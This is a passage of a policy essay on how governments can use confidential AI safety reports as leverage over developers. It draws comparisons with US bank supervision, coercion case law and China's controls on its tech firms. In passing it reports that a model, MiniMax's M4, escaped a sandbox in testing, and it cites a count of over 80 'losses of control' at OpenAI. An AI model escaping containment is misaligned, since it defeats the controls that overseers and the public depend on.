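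### Do several overseers limit one another?

Several governments now receive some of the same information. One view is that this makes each government less dangerous, since an official cannot profit from keeping a secret that others also know. The opposing view is that each new overseer is another party that can pressure the same few companies.

The bargaining model shows that both can be true. Suppose again that one official knows of the hypothetical developer's jailbreak, and that the 40% chance of a delay makes a promise to overlook it worth $380 million. Now suppose that a second government has the same report and, whatever the first official does, has a 50% chance of keeping the model off the same market. The chance that at least one of them acts is

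1 − (0.60 × 0.50) = 70%,

so the expected loss rises to $665 million. If the first official promises to do nothing, a 50% chance remains, with an expected loss of $475 million. The promise is now worth only the difference, $190 million.

The second government has nearly doubled the pressure on the developer and halved what the first official can demand for a favour. Both changes are good for safety, because fixing the jailbreak protects the developer from both governments, while a private deal protects it from only one.

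The result depends on the two sanctions overlapping. If Washington delayed a release in the United States and Brussels withdrew the model in Europe, the developer would lose different customers in each market, and the losses would add up. Each government could then demand concessions worth the full loss it could impose, in exchange for not acting. At present no U.S. state can block a release under its reporting law, so the most powerful sanctions belong to Washington and Brussels and mostly affect different markets. On this point, the view that each additional overseer adds leverage is closer to the truth.

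Overseers can also limit one another by comparing what they know. When Bonta published OpenAI's count of more than 80 losses of control, he gave the Commission a figure it could compare with the company's answers about its incidents. If another government acted on a flaw that an official had quietly overlooked, that official would have to explain overlooking it. This check works even when the sanctions don't overlap, but it requires the governments to share information or publish some of it.

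*New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Keshav Narayan, 2026) proposes that New York give other states access to its reports through a secure platform that financial regulators already use. A developer could then no longer rely on the discretion of one New York office. But a state without its own reporting law would gain leverage without the limits its legislature might have set, and every additional reader makes a leak more likely. Sharing would be safer if each recipient had to accept New York's confidentiality rules and record what it did with a report.

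Several governments are a weak check if one of them can control what the others do. The US administration has used lawsuits and broadband funding against state AI laws, and its testing centre is tasked with defending American companies against foreign regulation. Governments could also agree with each other. If the US, Californian and EU governments all wanted the same improper concession, a developer could turn only to the courts. Their different voters and interests make such agreement less likely, but they have little reason to protect a company that is unpopular everywhere.

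There is too little evidence to settle the argument. New York's law is not yet in force, the Commission has had its powers for four months, and California's law is less than a year old. No government is known to have exposed or blocked another's misuse of a safety report. California's first summary of incidents is due in 2027 and New York's in 2028, but both will omit company names, so readers will be unable to tell whether officials treated one developer more gently than another.

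## What bank supervision shows about secret regulatory information

The AI reporting laws are too new to show what officials do with companies' secrets over the long run, but American bank supervision has a much longer record. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a branch of the Treasury, has supervised national banks for more than 160 years. The Federal Reserve, which is the central bank, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits, supervise most other banks. All three can penalize banks and learn confidential facts about them.

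### How examiners get what they ask for

Examiners supervise the largest banks continuously. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies*, an essay that recommends the same treatment for frontier developers, reports that in 2014 the Federal Reserve kept a team of 15 to 20 people on each of the eight most important bank groups. The banks sent daily, weekly, monthly and quarterly reports, and reading them took up most of the examiners' time. Examiners can also demand almost any document, attend internal meetings and question staff.

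Bank examiners summarize their findings in a rating called CAMELS, which stands for capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity (the ability to pay out cash on demand) and sensitivity to market changes such as rising interest rates. They grade each part, and the bank as a whole, from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). A bad rating can raise the price of deposit insurance or hold up a merger, so a bank has good reason to satisfy its examiners before they order anything.

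Banks make most of the changes supervisors want without a formal order. An examiner who finds a weakness usually records it as a "matter requiring attention", and the bank's directors have to respond with a plan. If they do too little, the agency can lower the bank's rating or ask them to sign a private memorandum of understanding. A formal order, which the agency normally publishes, tends to come last. A bank can appeal a rating inside the agency, but it will still have to deal with the same examiners afterwards.

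The law forbids a bank to disclose what examiners learn and conclude about it, which is called confidential supervisory information. A bank that wants to show such material to an outsider generally has to give the FDIC good cause in writing and wait up to 20 working days for an answer, according to Dailey. The OCC argues in its *Bulletin 2026-37* (2026) that confidentiality underpins effective supervision. Secrecy also prevents bank runs. Depositors who heard that their bank had a rating of 4 might all withdraw their money at once and cause the bank to fail while examiners were still trying to fix its problems.

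The ban protects examiners as well as banks. OpenAI could complain publicly when officials asked it to limit GPT-5.6, and Anthropic could publish its side of the dispute over Fable 5. But a bank that told a newspaper about an examiner's demand to drop a customer would probably be breaking the law, and the customer might never learn why it had lost its account.

In the summer of 2026 the FDIC and the OCC proposed to relax these rules. Simpson Thacher's *FDIC and OCC Propose New Frameworks for Disclosure of Confidential Supervisory Information* (2026) explains that banks could share the material with affiliates, service providers and possible merger partners without asking permission each time, subject to conditions. The OCC would also let banks give it to a trade association that compiles it anonymously. Banks could then find out whether a demand that an examiner calls routine is in fact routine.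 Neither proposal lists journalists or former customers among the people a bank may tell.

### Does supervision make banks safer?

The effect of supervision is hard to measure because examiners spend extra time on troubled banks, so heavily supervised banks can look worse than others even if supervision helps. Kandrac and Schlusche (2021), in *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking*, avoided this problem by studying an accidental drop in supervision. In 1983, the federal regulator of savings and loan associations, which mainly financed housing, moved a regional office from Little Rock to Dallas. Only 11 of the 48 supervisory staff moved with it, and the number of examinations fell by roughly a third.

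The move was unrelated to how much risk the local lenders were taking, so the study could compare them with similar lenders in other regions. With fewer examiners watching, the local lenders grew faster and moved into riskier property loans. This is fairly strong evidence that examiners had been restraining them.

*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) used a different natural experiment. Many state-chartered banks alternate between state and federal examiners on a fixed schedule, so the same bank gets ratings from both. Federal examiners downgraded banks about twice as often as state examiners did. Banks also held more capital and reported more bad loans under federal examination. Supervision evidently changes what banks do, but a bank's rating also depends on who examines it, so examiners have a worrying amount of discretion in a secret process.

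Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology start-ups, failed in March 2023 although its supervisors knew about many of its weaknesses. The Federal Reserve's *Review of the Federal Reserve's Supervision and Regulation of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) counted 31 open supervisory findings when the bank failed, about three times the average for similar banks. In late 2021 examiners had criticised its planning for a shortage of cash. In 2022 they began drafting a memorandum of understanding, but more than seven months later they had not delivered it. On 9 March depositors withdrew over $40 billion, and the bank closed the next day.

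The review blamed the bank's managers first. It also found that supervisors did not grasp how serious the bank's problems were as it grew, and did not act forcefully enough on the ones they identified. The supervisors had informational leverage but barely used it. In the p × L model, a bank that collects 31 findings without a serious penalty learns that p is small.

Secrecy kept outsiders from making up for this. Investors, legislators and large depositors could read the examiners' letters only after the failure, when the Federal Reserve released them. Publishing the letters earlier might have forced the managers to act, but it might only have started the run sooner.

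### Operation Choke Point

Supervisors have also been accused of using their power over banks to hurt lawful businesses they disliked. Operation Choke Point began in 2013 as a Justice Department campaign against consumer fraud. Fraudsters who take money from people's accounts need a bank to process the payments, so prosecutors investigated the banks and payment companies that served them. Payday lenders, which make small, expensive short-term loans and are legal in many states, complained that banks were dropping them too. The FDIC had published a list of merchant types it associated with high risk, which included tobacco and ammunition sellers as well as Ponzi schemes. It withdrew the list in 2014.

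The extent of the FDIC's pressure is disputed. In 2014 the staff of the House oversight committee accused the operation of illegally choking off legitimate businesses, and President Trump called it "well-documented and systemic" in an August 2025 order on access to banking. The FDIC's inspector general, an internal watchdog, concluded in 2015 that the agency's part in the operation had been inconsequential. But the same office later criticised how FDIC officials had pressed several banks to give up legal loans against expected tax refunds. This is decent evidence that some supervisors abused their discretion, but weaker evidence of a coordinated FDIC campaign.

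### The crypto letters

The evidence about cryptocurrency is better because a lawsuit produced the documents. In 2022 and 2023, the FDIC wrote privately to about two dozen banks, asking them to pause or not expand their crypto activities. Coinbase, a large crypto exchange, suspected an effort to keep banks away from its industry. History Associates, a research firm acting for Coinbase, requested the letters under the Freedom of Information Act and sued when the FDIC refused.

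The FDIC released heavily redacted copies of the letters in December 2024 and fuller ones the next month. One letter in FDIC (2025), dated 21 October 2022, went to the directors of a bank that had discussed a planned crypto service for its customers with the agency almost a year and a half earlier. In February 2025, under new leadership, the FDIC published many more documents. According to BitDegree's *FDIC Pays $188,440, Drops Fight Over Withheld Crypto Pause Letters*, a judge ruled that the agency had broken the disclosure law by withholding letters without reviewing each one. The $188,440 covered legal fees.

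Grewal (2025), testifying to Congress for Coinbase, cited an October 2023 report in which the FDIC's inspector general found that the agency gave the banks no timetable for its review and did not explain what would end it. A "pause" with no stated end is close to a ban, and a bank could hardly challenge it because there was no decision to appeal. Dean Ball made much the same complaint about the White House's review of new AI models.

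Regulators had a reasonable case for caution. The crypto exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, and Silvergate, a bank that specialised in crypto customers, suffered a run on its deposits and announced the following March that it would close. A private request also takes effect much faster than a new rule, and keeping it private avoids alarming the bank's depositors. In January 2023 the three agencies said publicly that they neither prohibited nor discouraged banks from serving any lawful class of customer.

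The letters are partly consistent with that statement, because they dealt with crypto services that banks wanted to offer and did not tell banks to close crypto companies' accounts. They are therefore better evidence of unaccountable delay than of "debanking" (cutting off a customer's access to banks). But the need for speed does not explain the missing timetable. The public also could not read the first letters for almost three years, and then only because a company with enough money to sue did so.

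### Removing "reputation risk"

Critics of both episodes blamed a vague supervisory concept called reputation risk, which is the danger that bad publicity, for example about a bank's customers, will hurt the bank. The OCC made it one of nine official categories of risk in 1995. The OCC, the FDIC and the Federal Reserve all dropped it from their examinations in 2025. The OCC and the FDIC then wrote the change into a joint rule, published in April 2026 and in force since 9 June. The Federal Reserve proposed its own version in February, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *OCC and FDIC Issue Reputational Risk Final Rule* (2026).

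The joint rule (FDIC, 2026) forbids the two agencies from criticising a bank over reputation risk or encouraging it to drop a customer because of the customer's political or religious views, protected speech, or lawful but politically disfavoured business.

The agencies had good evidence that reputation risk was of little use as a concept, but weaker evidence that it had been abused. The OCC found that its reputation ratings did not help predict bank failures once it took CAMELS ratings into account, whereas its ratings of basic financial risks did. When commenters objected that the agencies had not shown that reputation risk caused debanking, the agencies answered that the potential for misuse was reason enough to remove it.

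Other commenters defended the old practice as an early warning of predatory lending or fraudulent accounts. The agencies replied that both remain illegal and that examiners will still look for them. That answer is fair for conduct that already breaks a law, but less so for conduct that is only starting to look suspicious.

The rule may also be easy to evade. Examiners can still criticise a bank over credit, market or operational risk, including cybersecurity and illicit finance, as long as the criticism is not a pretext. An examiner who dislikes a customer could cite one of these risks as the reason for objecting, and because examinations are secret, few people could detect the pretext.

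### When does pressure become coercion?

The main constitutional limit on informal pressure comes from *Bantam Books, Inc. v. Sullivan* (1963), which the Congressional Research Service's *Government Coercion of Private Speech* (2024) summarises. A Rhode Island commission sent book distributors lists of publications it considered objectionable for minors. It reminded them that it had a duty to recommend prosecutions and that the police had the lists, and officers later visited to check. The Supreme Court held that this informal censorship violated the First Amendment.

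Officials may try to persuade a company to suppress somebody's speech, but they may not coerce it into doing so. To tell the difference, several appeals courts look at the official's tone, whether the official has regulatory power over the company, whether the company felt threatened, and whether the official mentioned bad consequences. A bank examiner would nearly always have regulatory power over the bank involved.

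*Murthy v. Missouri* (2024) showed how hard it can be for outsiders to bring such a case. Two states and several social media users accused the Biden administration of pressuring platforms to remove posts about COVID-19. The Court dismissed the case 6–3 without deciding whether officials had coerced anyone. Howe explains in *Justices side with Biden over government's influence on social media content moderation* that the users could not show a "concrete link" between the officials' messages and the restrictions on their own posts, partly because the platforms had removed similar material before the officials got involved. They also could not show that they were likely to be harmed in this way again.

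The case ended in March 2026 with a settlement that a judge can enforce for ten years. According to Cowboy State Daily's *Biden-Era Social Media Censorship Lawsuit Ends* (2026), it bars the surgeon general and two agencies from using threats to make five platforms censor protected speech, but it covers only the people and states that sued. A future plaintiff would still have to trace the harm to officials, which is even harder when the law forbids the company to reveal what the officials asked for.

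*NRA v. Vullo*, decided the same year, was more favourable to plaintiffs. Besides the alleged private offer to Lloyd's, Vullo had sent banks and insurers guidance letters urging them to consider the "reputational risks" of dealing with the NRA. The Court held that an official can coerce a company with an inducement as well as a threat, so an offer to overlook violations may be unconstitutional.

After the ruling, the appeals court blocked the NRA's claim for damages from Vullo by granting her qualified immunity, which shields officials unless earlier law clearly prohibited what they did. *Gun-speech case fails on qualified immunity* (Second Circuit Civil Rights Blog, 2025) explains that earlier cases mostly concerned pressure on companies that carried somebody's speech, such as book distributors. Vullo had pressured insurers over illegal insurance, so a reasonable official might have thought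 this pressure was permissible.

The NRA objected in its *Petition for Writ of Certiorari* (2025) that the law must already have been clear, because the Supreme Court had said it was not breaking new ground. This is a strong argument, but the Court declined to hear it. The NRA had spent almost eight years in court without a trial on whether the alleged bargain took place.

Later officials will find it harder to claim they did not know the rule, because the 2024 decision spells it out. But the rule protects only speech. It would cover an official who offered to ignore a jailbreak if a developer cut off the president's critics, but probably not one who made the same offer in return for a data centre in a particular state.

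### Ball's comparison with banks

Ball defends a company's right to refuse a sale to the government, but he expects some public oversight of frontier developers and has suggested bank supervision as a model. In a March 2026 interview, summarised in TBPN Digest's *Dean Ball* (2026), he argued that officials should oversee the company and not approve each product, just as they supervise a bank without approving each loan. He has since joined OpenAI, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, and such a system would cover that company.

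Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) made the fuller argument, which predates that job, in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*. They proposed regulating any company that spends above a certain level, for example $1 billion a year on AI research and development. They argued that a drug that has left the factory rarely becomes more dangerous because of something its maker does later, but a failure inside a bank can make a safe product risky overnight. They thought AI was more like banking, because much of the danger comes from how a developer guards its secrets, uses its models internally and responds to new attacks.

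A bank-style supervisor would also avoid one problem with the Commerce Department's testing centre, which sees little except the models that companies bring to it. But the supervisor would have a great deal of informational leverage. Wills (2025), in *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, favours supervision for AI, yet argues that governments should use it only where no other form of regulation would work and the goal is worth the risk of giving officials so much discretion. According to SmarterX, Ball himself proposed a milder system in June 2026, in which government-certified private auditors would check each developer against its own published safety framework. Officials might then see an auditor's conclusions without holding all of the company's secrets.

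The usual reason for secrecy in banking applies only partly to AI developers. A developer has no depositors whose sudden withdrawals could ruin it. Publishing an unfixed jailbreak would help attackers, but that risk mostly disappears once the developer fixes the flaw. The risk also doesn't justify stopping a developer from telling the public what an official demanded.

The biggest difference is the number of companies. The United States has more than 4,000 banks, while Ball and Ramakrishnan counted five to ten frontier developers. Having so few developers makes supervision easier in one way. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* notes that the Federal Reserve gave its most intensive supervision to only eight bank groups, so the government could have the resources to watch a handful of developers just as closely.

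But a small industry makes it much harder to check the supervisors. Suppose they normally sanction 10% of banks in a year, but secretly sanction banks they dislike at twice that rate. If they dislike 400 banks, they will sanction about 80 of them instead of the expected 40. Chance would rarely move the number by more than about 12, so an auditor with access to the files would notice. If they dislike one of five AI developers and sanction it, the auditor has only one case, which fits fair treatment almost as well as unfair treatment.

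The same problem affects the OCC's plan for anonymous compilations. A trade association can describe how examiners treated hundreds of banks without identifying any of them. With only five developers, most readers could guess which one had reported an unusual demand, and so could the official who made it.

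## China's control of its technology and AI companies

American bank examiners work mostly in secret, but lawsuits and inspectors general have exposed some of their mistakes. Chinese companies have much weaker protection from regulators. The Communist Party leads both the regulators and the courts, and voters cannot remove it. China therefore shows how government leverage over companies works when the government faces few limits.

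### Approval before release

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates and censors the internet, is both a Party and a government body. Since March 2022 it has required companies to register recommendation algorithms that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. A company must describe the algorithm and submit its own risk assessment within ten working days of launching the service. The CAC publishes a short description of the algorithm but not the assessment.

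Rules for generative AI, in force since 15 August 2023, go further. A company that wants to offer the public a chatbot that could influence public opinion must carry out a security assessment and file it with the CAC. Officials call this a filing, but it works as an approval because the company waits for clearance before it launches. The company sends its local CAC office the assessment, its test questions, its list of blocked keywords and its rules for labelling training data. Local officials then test the service and pass the application to Beijing.

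A February 2024 technical standard lists 31 risks that the assessment covers, ranging from discrimination and leaks of personal data to calls to overthrow the socialist system. The company draws at least 1,000 questions from a test bank, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of forbidden questions but no more than 5% of a sample it should answer, so a developer cannot pass by blocking every sensitive subject. Companies must therefore accept political censorship and privacy protection as parts of the same procedure.

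The CAC had cleared 302 services by the end of 2024, and it publishes their names. The US government was still improvising its review of new models when Compliance Week's *China's "Mythos moment" is coming. Its release gate is already built* (2026) pointed to the system China already had. China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) reports that enforcement of China's AI rules intensified in 2026, partly because of new requirements to label AI-generated content.

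### Small shares and Party committees

The state can also gain influence over a company through what are often called golden shares, where a state fund typically buys 1% of an important subsidiary and receives rights far greater than a 1% stake would normally carry. In April 2021 a state-owned entity bought 1% of ByteDance's main Beijing subsidiary and gained the right to appoint one of its three directors. A fund linked to the CAC took a similar stake in an Alibaba subsidiary in January 2023. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, has said that its subsidiary needed the arrangement for a Chinese news licence and that the arrangement does not affect its business abroad. Even so, a state-appointed director sees internal plans that a regulator would otherwise have to request.

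Party committees give officials another source of information. The Party's constitution calls for a Party organisation in any workplace with at least three Party members, and company law obliges firms to support its activities. The committee helps make major decisions in state-owned companies, but its influence in private ones varies widely, and some committees do little more than hold study sessions. Still, managers can seldom be sure what the committee tells officials, and this uncertainty adds to the officials' leverage.

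### Ant Group and Alibaba

Jack Ma founded Alibaba, then China's largest e-commerce company, and controlled its financial affiliate, Ant Group, which runs the payment app Alipay. In autumn 2020 Ant was preparing to sell about $34 billion of shares in Shanghai and Hong Kong, which would have been the largest stock market debut in history. Then the state intervened:

- **24 October 2020:** In a speech in Shanghai, Ma accused Chinese banks of a "pawnshop" mentality and complained that regulators were stifling innovation.
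- **2 November:** Four regulators summoned Ma and Ant's top managers.
- **3 November:** The Shanghai exchange suspended the share sale, two days before trading was due to start.
- **24 December:** The market regulator announced an antitrust investigation of Alibaba.
- **10 April 2021:** It fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan ($2.8 billion), or 4% of the company's 2019 sales in China.
- **12 April 2021:** Ant agreed to become a financial holding company under the central bank's supervision.
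- **January 2023:** Ma gave up control of Ant, and his share of the votes fell from more than 50% to about 6%.
- **July 2023:** Regulators fined Ant and its subsidiaries about 7.1 billion yuan (just under $1 billion) and said that they had dealt with most of the problems.

Ant's lending posed a real financial risk. Ant had arranged loans worth about 2.1 trillion yuan to consumers and small businesses but kept only about 2% of them on its own books, while banks and investors held the rest. If a borrower defaulted on a typical 10,000 yuan loan, Ant would lose 200 yuan and the others 9,800, although Ant had chosen the borrower and collected a fee. On the day they summoned Ma, regulators published a draft rule that would require online lenders to fund at least 30% of such joint loans. Ant would then lose 3,000 yuan on the same default and have a much stronger reason to lend carefully.

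The case against Alibaba was also sound. The market regulator found that since 2015 the company had forced merchants to sell only on its platforms, for example by lowering the search rankings of those that also sold elsewhere. Alibaba also had influence over news. In 2020 the CAC punished Weibo, a social network in which Alibaba held a stake of about 30%, for interfering with discussion of a scandal about an Alibaba executive.

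However, the timing suggests that the regulators were also responding to Ma's speech. They had already approved the share sale when he gave it, and if lending risk had been their only concern, they could have required changes before approving it. That November, The Wall Street Journal reported that President Xi Jinping had personally decided to stop the sale. Ma then disappeared from public view for almost three months.

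Ant's fines were small compared with the fall in its value. The planned share sale had valued Ant at about $315 billion, and a share buyback in 2023 valued it at about $79 billion. The $236 billion difference is more than 60 times the two fines combined. Tighter lending rules and a weaker economy explain some of the fall, and investors would probably have valued Ant lower under any government that made it hold more capital. Still, a company that looked only at the fines in Chinese law would badly underestimate what it could lose.

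Several public bodies gained authority. The central bank took over supervision of Ant as a whole and began to receive data on its consumer loans. The antitrust bureau rose in rank within the government and hired more staff. A company owned by the city of Hangzhou took 10% of Ant's consumer-lending business. Merchants and borrowers gained some protection but had no say in how officials would use their new powers.

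### Keeping AI inside the country

In 2026 officials concentrated on stopping AI technology and the people who build it from leaving China. In April the state planning agency ordered the American company Meta to undo its $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI start-up with Chinese founders. Officials also investigated whether Manus and other start-ups that had moved abroad had broken export law, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026). New rules on overseas investment followed in early June. They allow security reviews of foreign deals and cover companies that send technical experts abroad or train people there, according to China Money Network's *China Strengthens Oversight on Overseas Investments in Key Tech Sectors* (2026).

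Earlier in the year, the state began restricting foreign travel by leading AI staff at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek. In September it extended the restrictions to some of their families. *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026), a Bloomberg story in The Business Times, reports that spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives now need Beijing's approval for even a short trip. Bloomberg's sources did not know whether this applied to every executive under travel restrictions.

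A separate regulation has allowed formal exit bans since 15 September. The official text, in 新华网's *受权发布丨国务院关于出境入境管理的规定* (2026), lets the commerce ministry and other departments impose them on citizens who have broken export or technology-transfer rules in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security. It caps bans on two other grounds at three years but sets no limit for this one. Officials must normally give the person written reasons and explain how to seek a remedy, but they can withhold both if disclosure might affect national security. The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) reported that Chong Ja Ian of the National University of Singapore told AFP China had given itself a "wide remit".

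A fine falls on shareholders, and a chief executive can treat it as a business cost, but an exit ban affects the executive personally, and the travel rules can affect their children.

On 16 October the government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. They would ban exports of technology that uses AI to generate malicious code and restrict exports of tools that help find software flaws. *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026), citing a social media account linked to the state broadcaster, reports that the controls would also cover large models that used more than 10^26 computing operations in training (the same figure as in California's reporting law), have more than 2 trillion parameters, or rank among the world's ten most capable. *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), from the state-run newspaper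 Global Times, adds that models trained on the most sensitive national data would be banned from export.

Companies had to start registering exports on the day the draft appeared, although the public could comment until 15 November. The notice from the commerce ministry, 商务部 (2026), requires them to identify the foreign recipient, the technology, its use and its expected price. Registration covers sales, licences and any change that gives a foreigner control of the technology's owner. The ministry can add other cases later without a new regulation.

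Within a week, the social media account announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax, another leading developer, had registered and "obtained open-source and overseas licensing rights". The notice describes only a duty to register. If the announcement is accurate, companies were already treating registration as permission, much as American developers wait for approval.

Officials also investigate how developers use foreign models. InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026) cites a September Gizmodo report that the CAC was examining whether DeepSeek and Moonshot AI had passed users' requests to Anthropic's Claude.

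### Did the campaign curb abuse or teach obedience?

One reading of the past six years is that China did what American and European regulators had talked about for a decade. It stopped Alibaba, a dominant platform, from trapping merchants and made a huge lender bear more of its own risk. Alibaba had to report on its compliance for three years, and in 2024 the market regulator said the company had ended the practice. Ma also lost personal control over finance that many democracies would have found worrying. People who think AI executives have too much unelected power have good reason to take this record seriously.

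The other interpretation is that companies learned to heed the leadership's wishes as well as the law. On 17 August 2021, Xi called on rich people and businesses to return more to society in the name of "common prosperity". Tencent, which owns the messaging app WeChat, pledged 50 billion yuan the next day. Two weeks later Alibaba promised 100 billion, more than five times its antitrust fine. No court or regulator had ordered either payment. Nobody had to justify the demand or show that the companies had done anything wrong, though the money may well have done some good.

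Both readings can be true of the same decision, and with AI they are hard to tell apart. *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026, Global Times) reports that MiniMax removed some abilities from the public version of its M4 model and said it would offer them only to selected research institutions in China. In tests, M4 had broken modern encryption schemes and escaped from a sandbox, so a careful developer anywhere might have held those abilities back. But M4 has 2.7 trillion parameters, which is above the draft export threshold, and Beijing also wants those abilities kept in China.

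Angela Huyue Zhang, a legal scholar, explains in *High Wire* (2024) why Chinese regulation tends to swing between neglect and severity. When leaders want growth, agencies leave technology companies alone. When leaders turn against an industry, agencies compete to show their zeal and ease off only once the economic damage alarms the leadership. Events since 2023 fit this account. Officials began courting technology companies again that year, and in February 2025 Jack Ma sat in the front row at a meeting between Xi Jinping and business leaders. Ma returned after the leadership's priorities changed, and no court had ruled on how the state had treated him.

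### Do companies influence the state?

Chinese companies also influence the Party and the state. In *The Business of Lobbying in China* (2005), the political scientist Scott Kennedy found that firms regularly lobbied the central government and sometimes changed its policies. *Beyond Ownership* (2015), by Curtis Milhaupt and Wentong Zheng, argued that large Chinese firms, private or state-owned, succeed by building ties to officials, and that these ties let companies capture parts of the state and let the state capture companies. The founders or controllers of 95 of the 100 largest private firms had served in bodies such as national or local legislatures. Ant fits this pattern, since the Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that its indirect investors included a grandson of the former leader Jiang Zemin.

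Developers also seem to have influenced China's generative AI rules. An April 2023 draft would have required training data and answers to be true and accurate, which no developer could guarantee. After scholars and companies criticized the draft, the final version required developers to take effective measures to improve accuracy and exempted models not offered to the public.

Something similar may have happened with the export controls. In the early summer of 2026 the commerce ministry talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and the start-up Z.ai about limiting foreign access to the best models. Officials also raised possible restrictions on who could fund AI start-ups. The October draft was milder. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reported that foreigners could keep using Chinese models through apps, websites and programming interfaces. 谢 and 黄 (2026),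 in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, report for the state news agency Xinhua that the controls would apply when a company installs a restricted model abroad, and that licensing would be easier if the company uses its own cloud there. Companies that publish their models openly would get licences almost automatically.

A ministry spokesperson said that officials had listened to major companies beforehand, according to 凤凰网's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026). This is only moderate evidence of influence, because Beijing has its own reasons to want Chinese AI to spread. It does show how the relationship could become corporate-state fusion, in which the largest developers get a private hearing and the state gets their cooperation, while smaller companies and the public see only the result. Companies can soften the details of a policy, but Ma's experience suggests that they cannot safely oppose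 the leadership in public.

### What China shares with the United States and Europe

Many of China's tools have counterparts in the European Union and the United States. The European Union also fines dominant platforms a share of their turnover, and it can order a developer to withdraw an AI model. American bank examiners also see confidential information and make demands in private. Both the United States and China regulate AI exports on broad national security grounds. The Chinese draft is less restrictive on one point, since it does not limit foreigners' online use of a model, which the American order of June 2026 cut off.

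China differs most from the United States and Europe in what a company can do after the government acts against it. Chinese law lets companies sue government agencies, and people sometimes win cases against local officials. But the Party leads the courts, and in 2017 China's chief justice told judges to resist the idea of judicial independence. Alibaba accepted its fine on the day the regulator announced it and thanked the government for its oversight. Google, by contrast, spent years fighting a €4.34 billion European antitrust fine from 2018 and won a small reduction in 2022. Anthropic got an injunction against the Pentagon within weeks of suing.

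Chinese voters also cannot replace leaders who misuse their power, and the national legislature rarely resists them. In 2018 it voted 2,958 to 2 to abolish the two-term limit for presidents. An American administration can weaken the institutions that limit it, but it still faces elections and a Congress that the other party may control.

The press matters because governments can abuse their leverage most easily in secret. Chinese journalists sometimes expose misconduct by companies and local officials, but censors stop them from investigating the top leadership. The commerce ministry's talks with AI companies became public in July because three people spoke anonymously to Reuters, a foreign news agency. In the United States, Bloomberg published the Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic within days, and members of Congress soon demanded an explanation.

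## The conditions under which leverage serves accountability

Chinese companies have few ways to resist their government, while American and European companies have several. The table applies the six questions from the first section to each case.

| Case | Who held the information? | What law backed the sanction? | Did the demand concern safety? | Who else saw the evidence? | Could the company contest it? | Who held more power afterwards? |
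|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon and Anthropic | Everyone; the limits were public | Two procurement statutes | No, it would have removed limits on use | Two courts and the public | Yes, with an injunction in 17 days | The Pentagon |
| Export order on Anthropic | Officials, after Amazon's tip | A novel reading of export law | Yes | Anthropic and an outside expert | Barely | The executive |
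| GPT-5.6 | The White House and the Commerce Department | None | Apparently | Nobody outside the talks | No, there was no formal decision | The executive |
| FTC inquiry | The FTC | A general consumer law | Partly; it sought documents on incidents | Committees of Congress, if they ask | Yes, before handing over documents | Unclear so far |
| California and OpenAI | The attorney general | General state laws | Yes | A judge and the public | Yes, at trial | Unclear until a judge rules |
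| Testing institutes | AISI and the US centre | None of their own | Yes | Other agencies; in Britain, often the public | Yes, by refusing tests | In the US, possibly the White House |
| State reporting laws | State offices | Statutes with capped fines | Yes | Sometimes the attorney general | Yes, in court | Too early to tell |
| EU AI Act | The European Commission | A statute with large fines and withdrawal | Yes | National representatives and courts | Yes, usually while the measure applies | The Commission |
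| US bank supervision | Examiners | Statutes that leave wide discretion | Usually | Inspectors general; the public years later | Mostly inside the agency | Supervisors |
| China | Regulators and the Party | Broad laws and Party policy | Mixed with censorship and loyalty | Almost nobody | Rarely | The Party |

In nearly every case, the information went first to an executive body. The cases differ more in how freely one official could choose the sanction. California's attorney general must persuade a judge, who sets the penalty. The commerce secretary took two models offline by sending a letter, and officials delayed GPT-5.6 without sending one.

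No case shows an official trading a secret about an AI model for an unrelated favour. The closest is Vullo's alleged offer to Lloyd's, which concerned insurance and which no court has confirmed. The lack of examples is only mildly reassuring, because such a trade would be hard to detect. Several of the cases involve the same American administration in a single year, so the comparison can suggest but not prove which conditions matter.

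### A statute passed in advance

If a law is in place before a dispute, a company can know what officials may demand and what could happen if it refuses. The EU's AI Act is the best example, because it limits the Commission's demands to compliance and systemic risk. But the Pentagon also relied on a statute, and the D.C. Circuit read it broadly enough to cover a contract term that Anthropic had publicly defended. A statute restrains officials only if it defines both the danger and the sanction fairly narrowly.

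Narrow definitions go out of date quickly, though. California's law is less than a year old, and it may not cover the break-in at Hugging Face. Amodei says in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that Anthropic has had this problem with its own voluntary safety policy. A company following a fixed list of requirements is likely to spend most of its effort on rules that turn out to matter little, while the list omits some of the biggest risks. A company can rewrite its policy, but a legislature may take years to amend a law. The legislature can avoid part of the problem by setting the procedure, the kinds of harm and the maximum sanction in the law, and letting an agency update the technical thresholds through public rulemaking.

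### Testers who cannot punish

AISI's record suggests that developers will let testers find flaws in their systems if the testers cannot punish them. But testers who have no part in the decision are easy to ignore, as the Commerce Department's testers were in June.

A law could require testers to confirm a danger before officials impose a sanction. Officials could still choose to do nothing about a confirmed danger, but they couldn't punish a company for an unconfirmed one. Developers would have somewhat more reason to fear the testers, but that seems acceptable in exchange for sanctions that depend on evidence.

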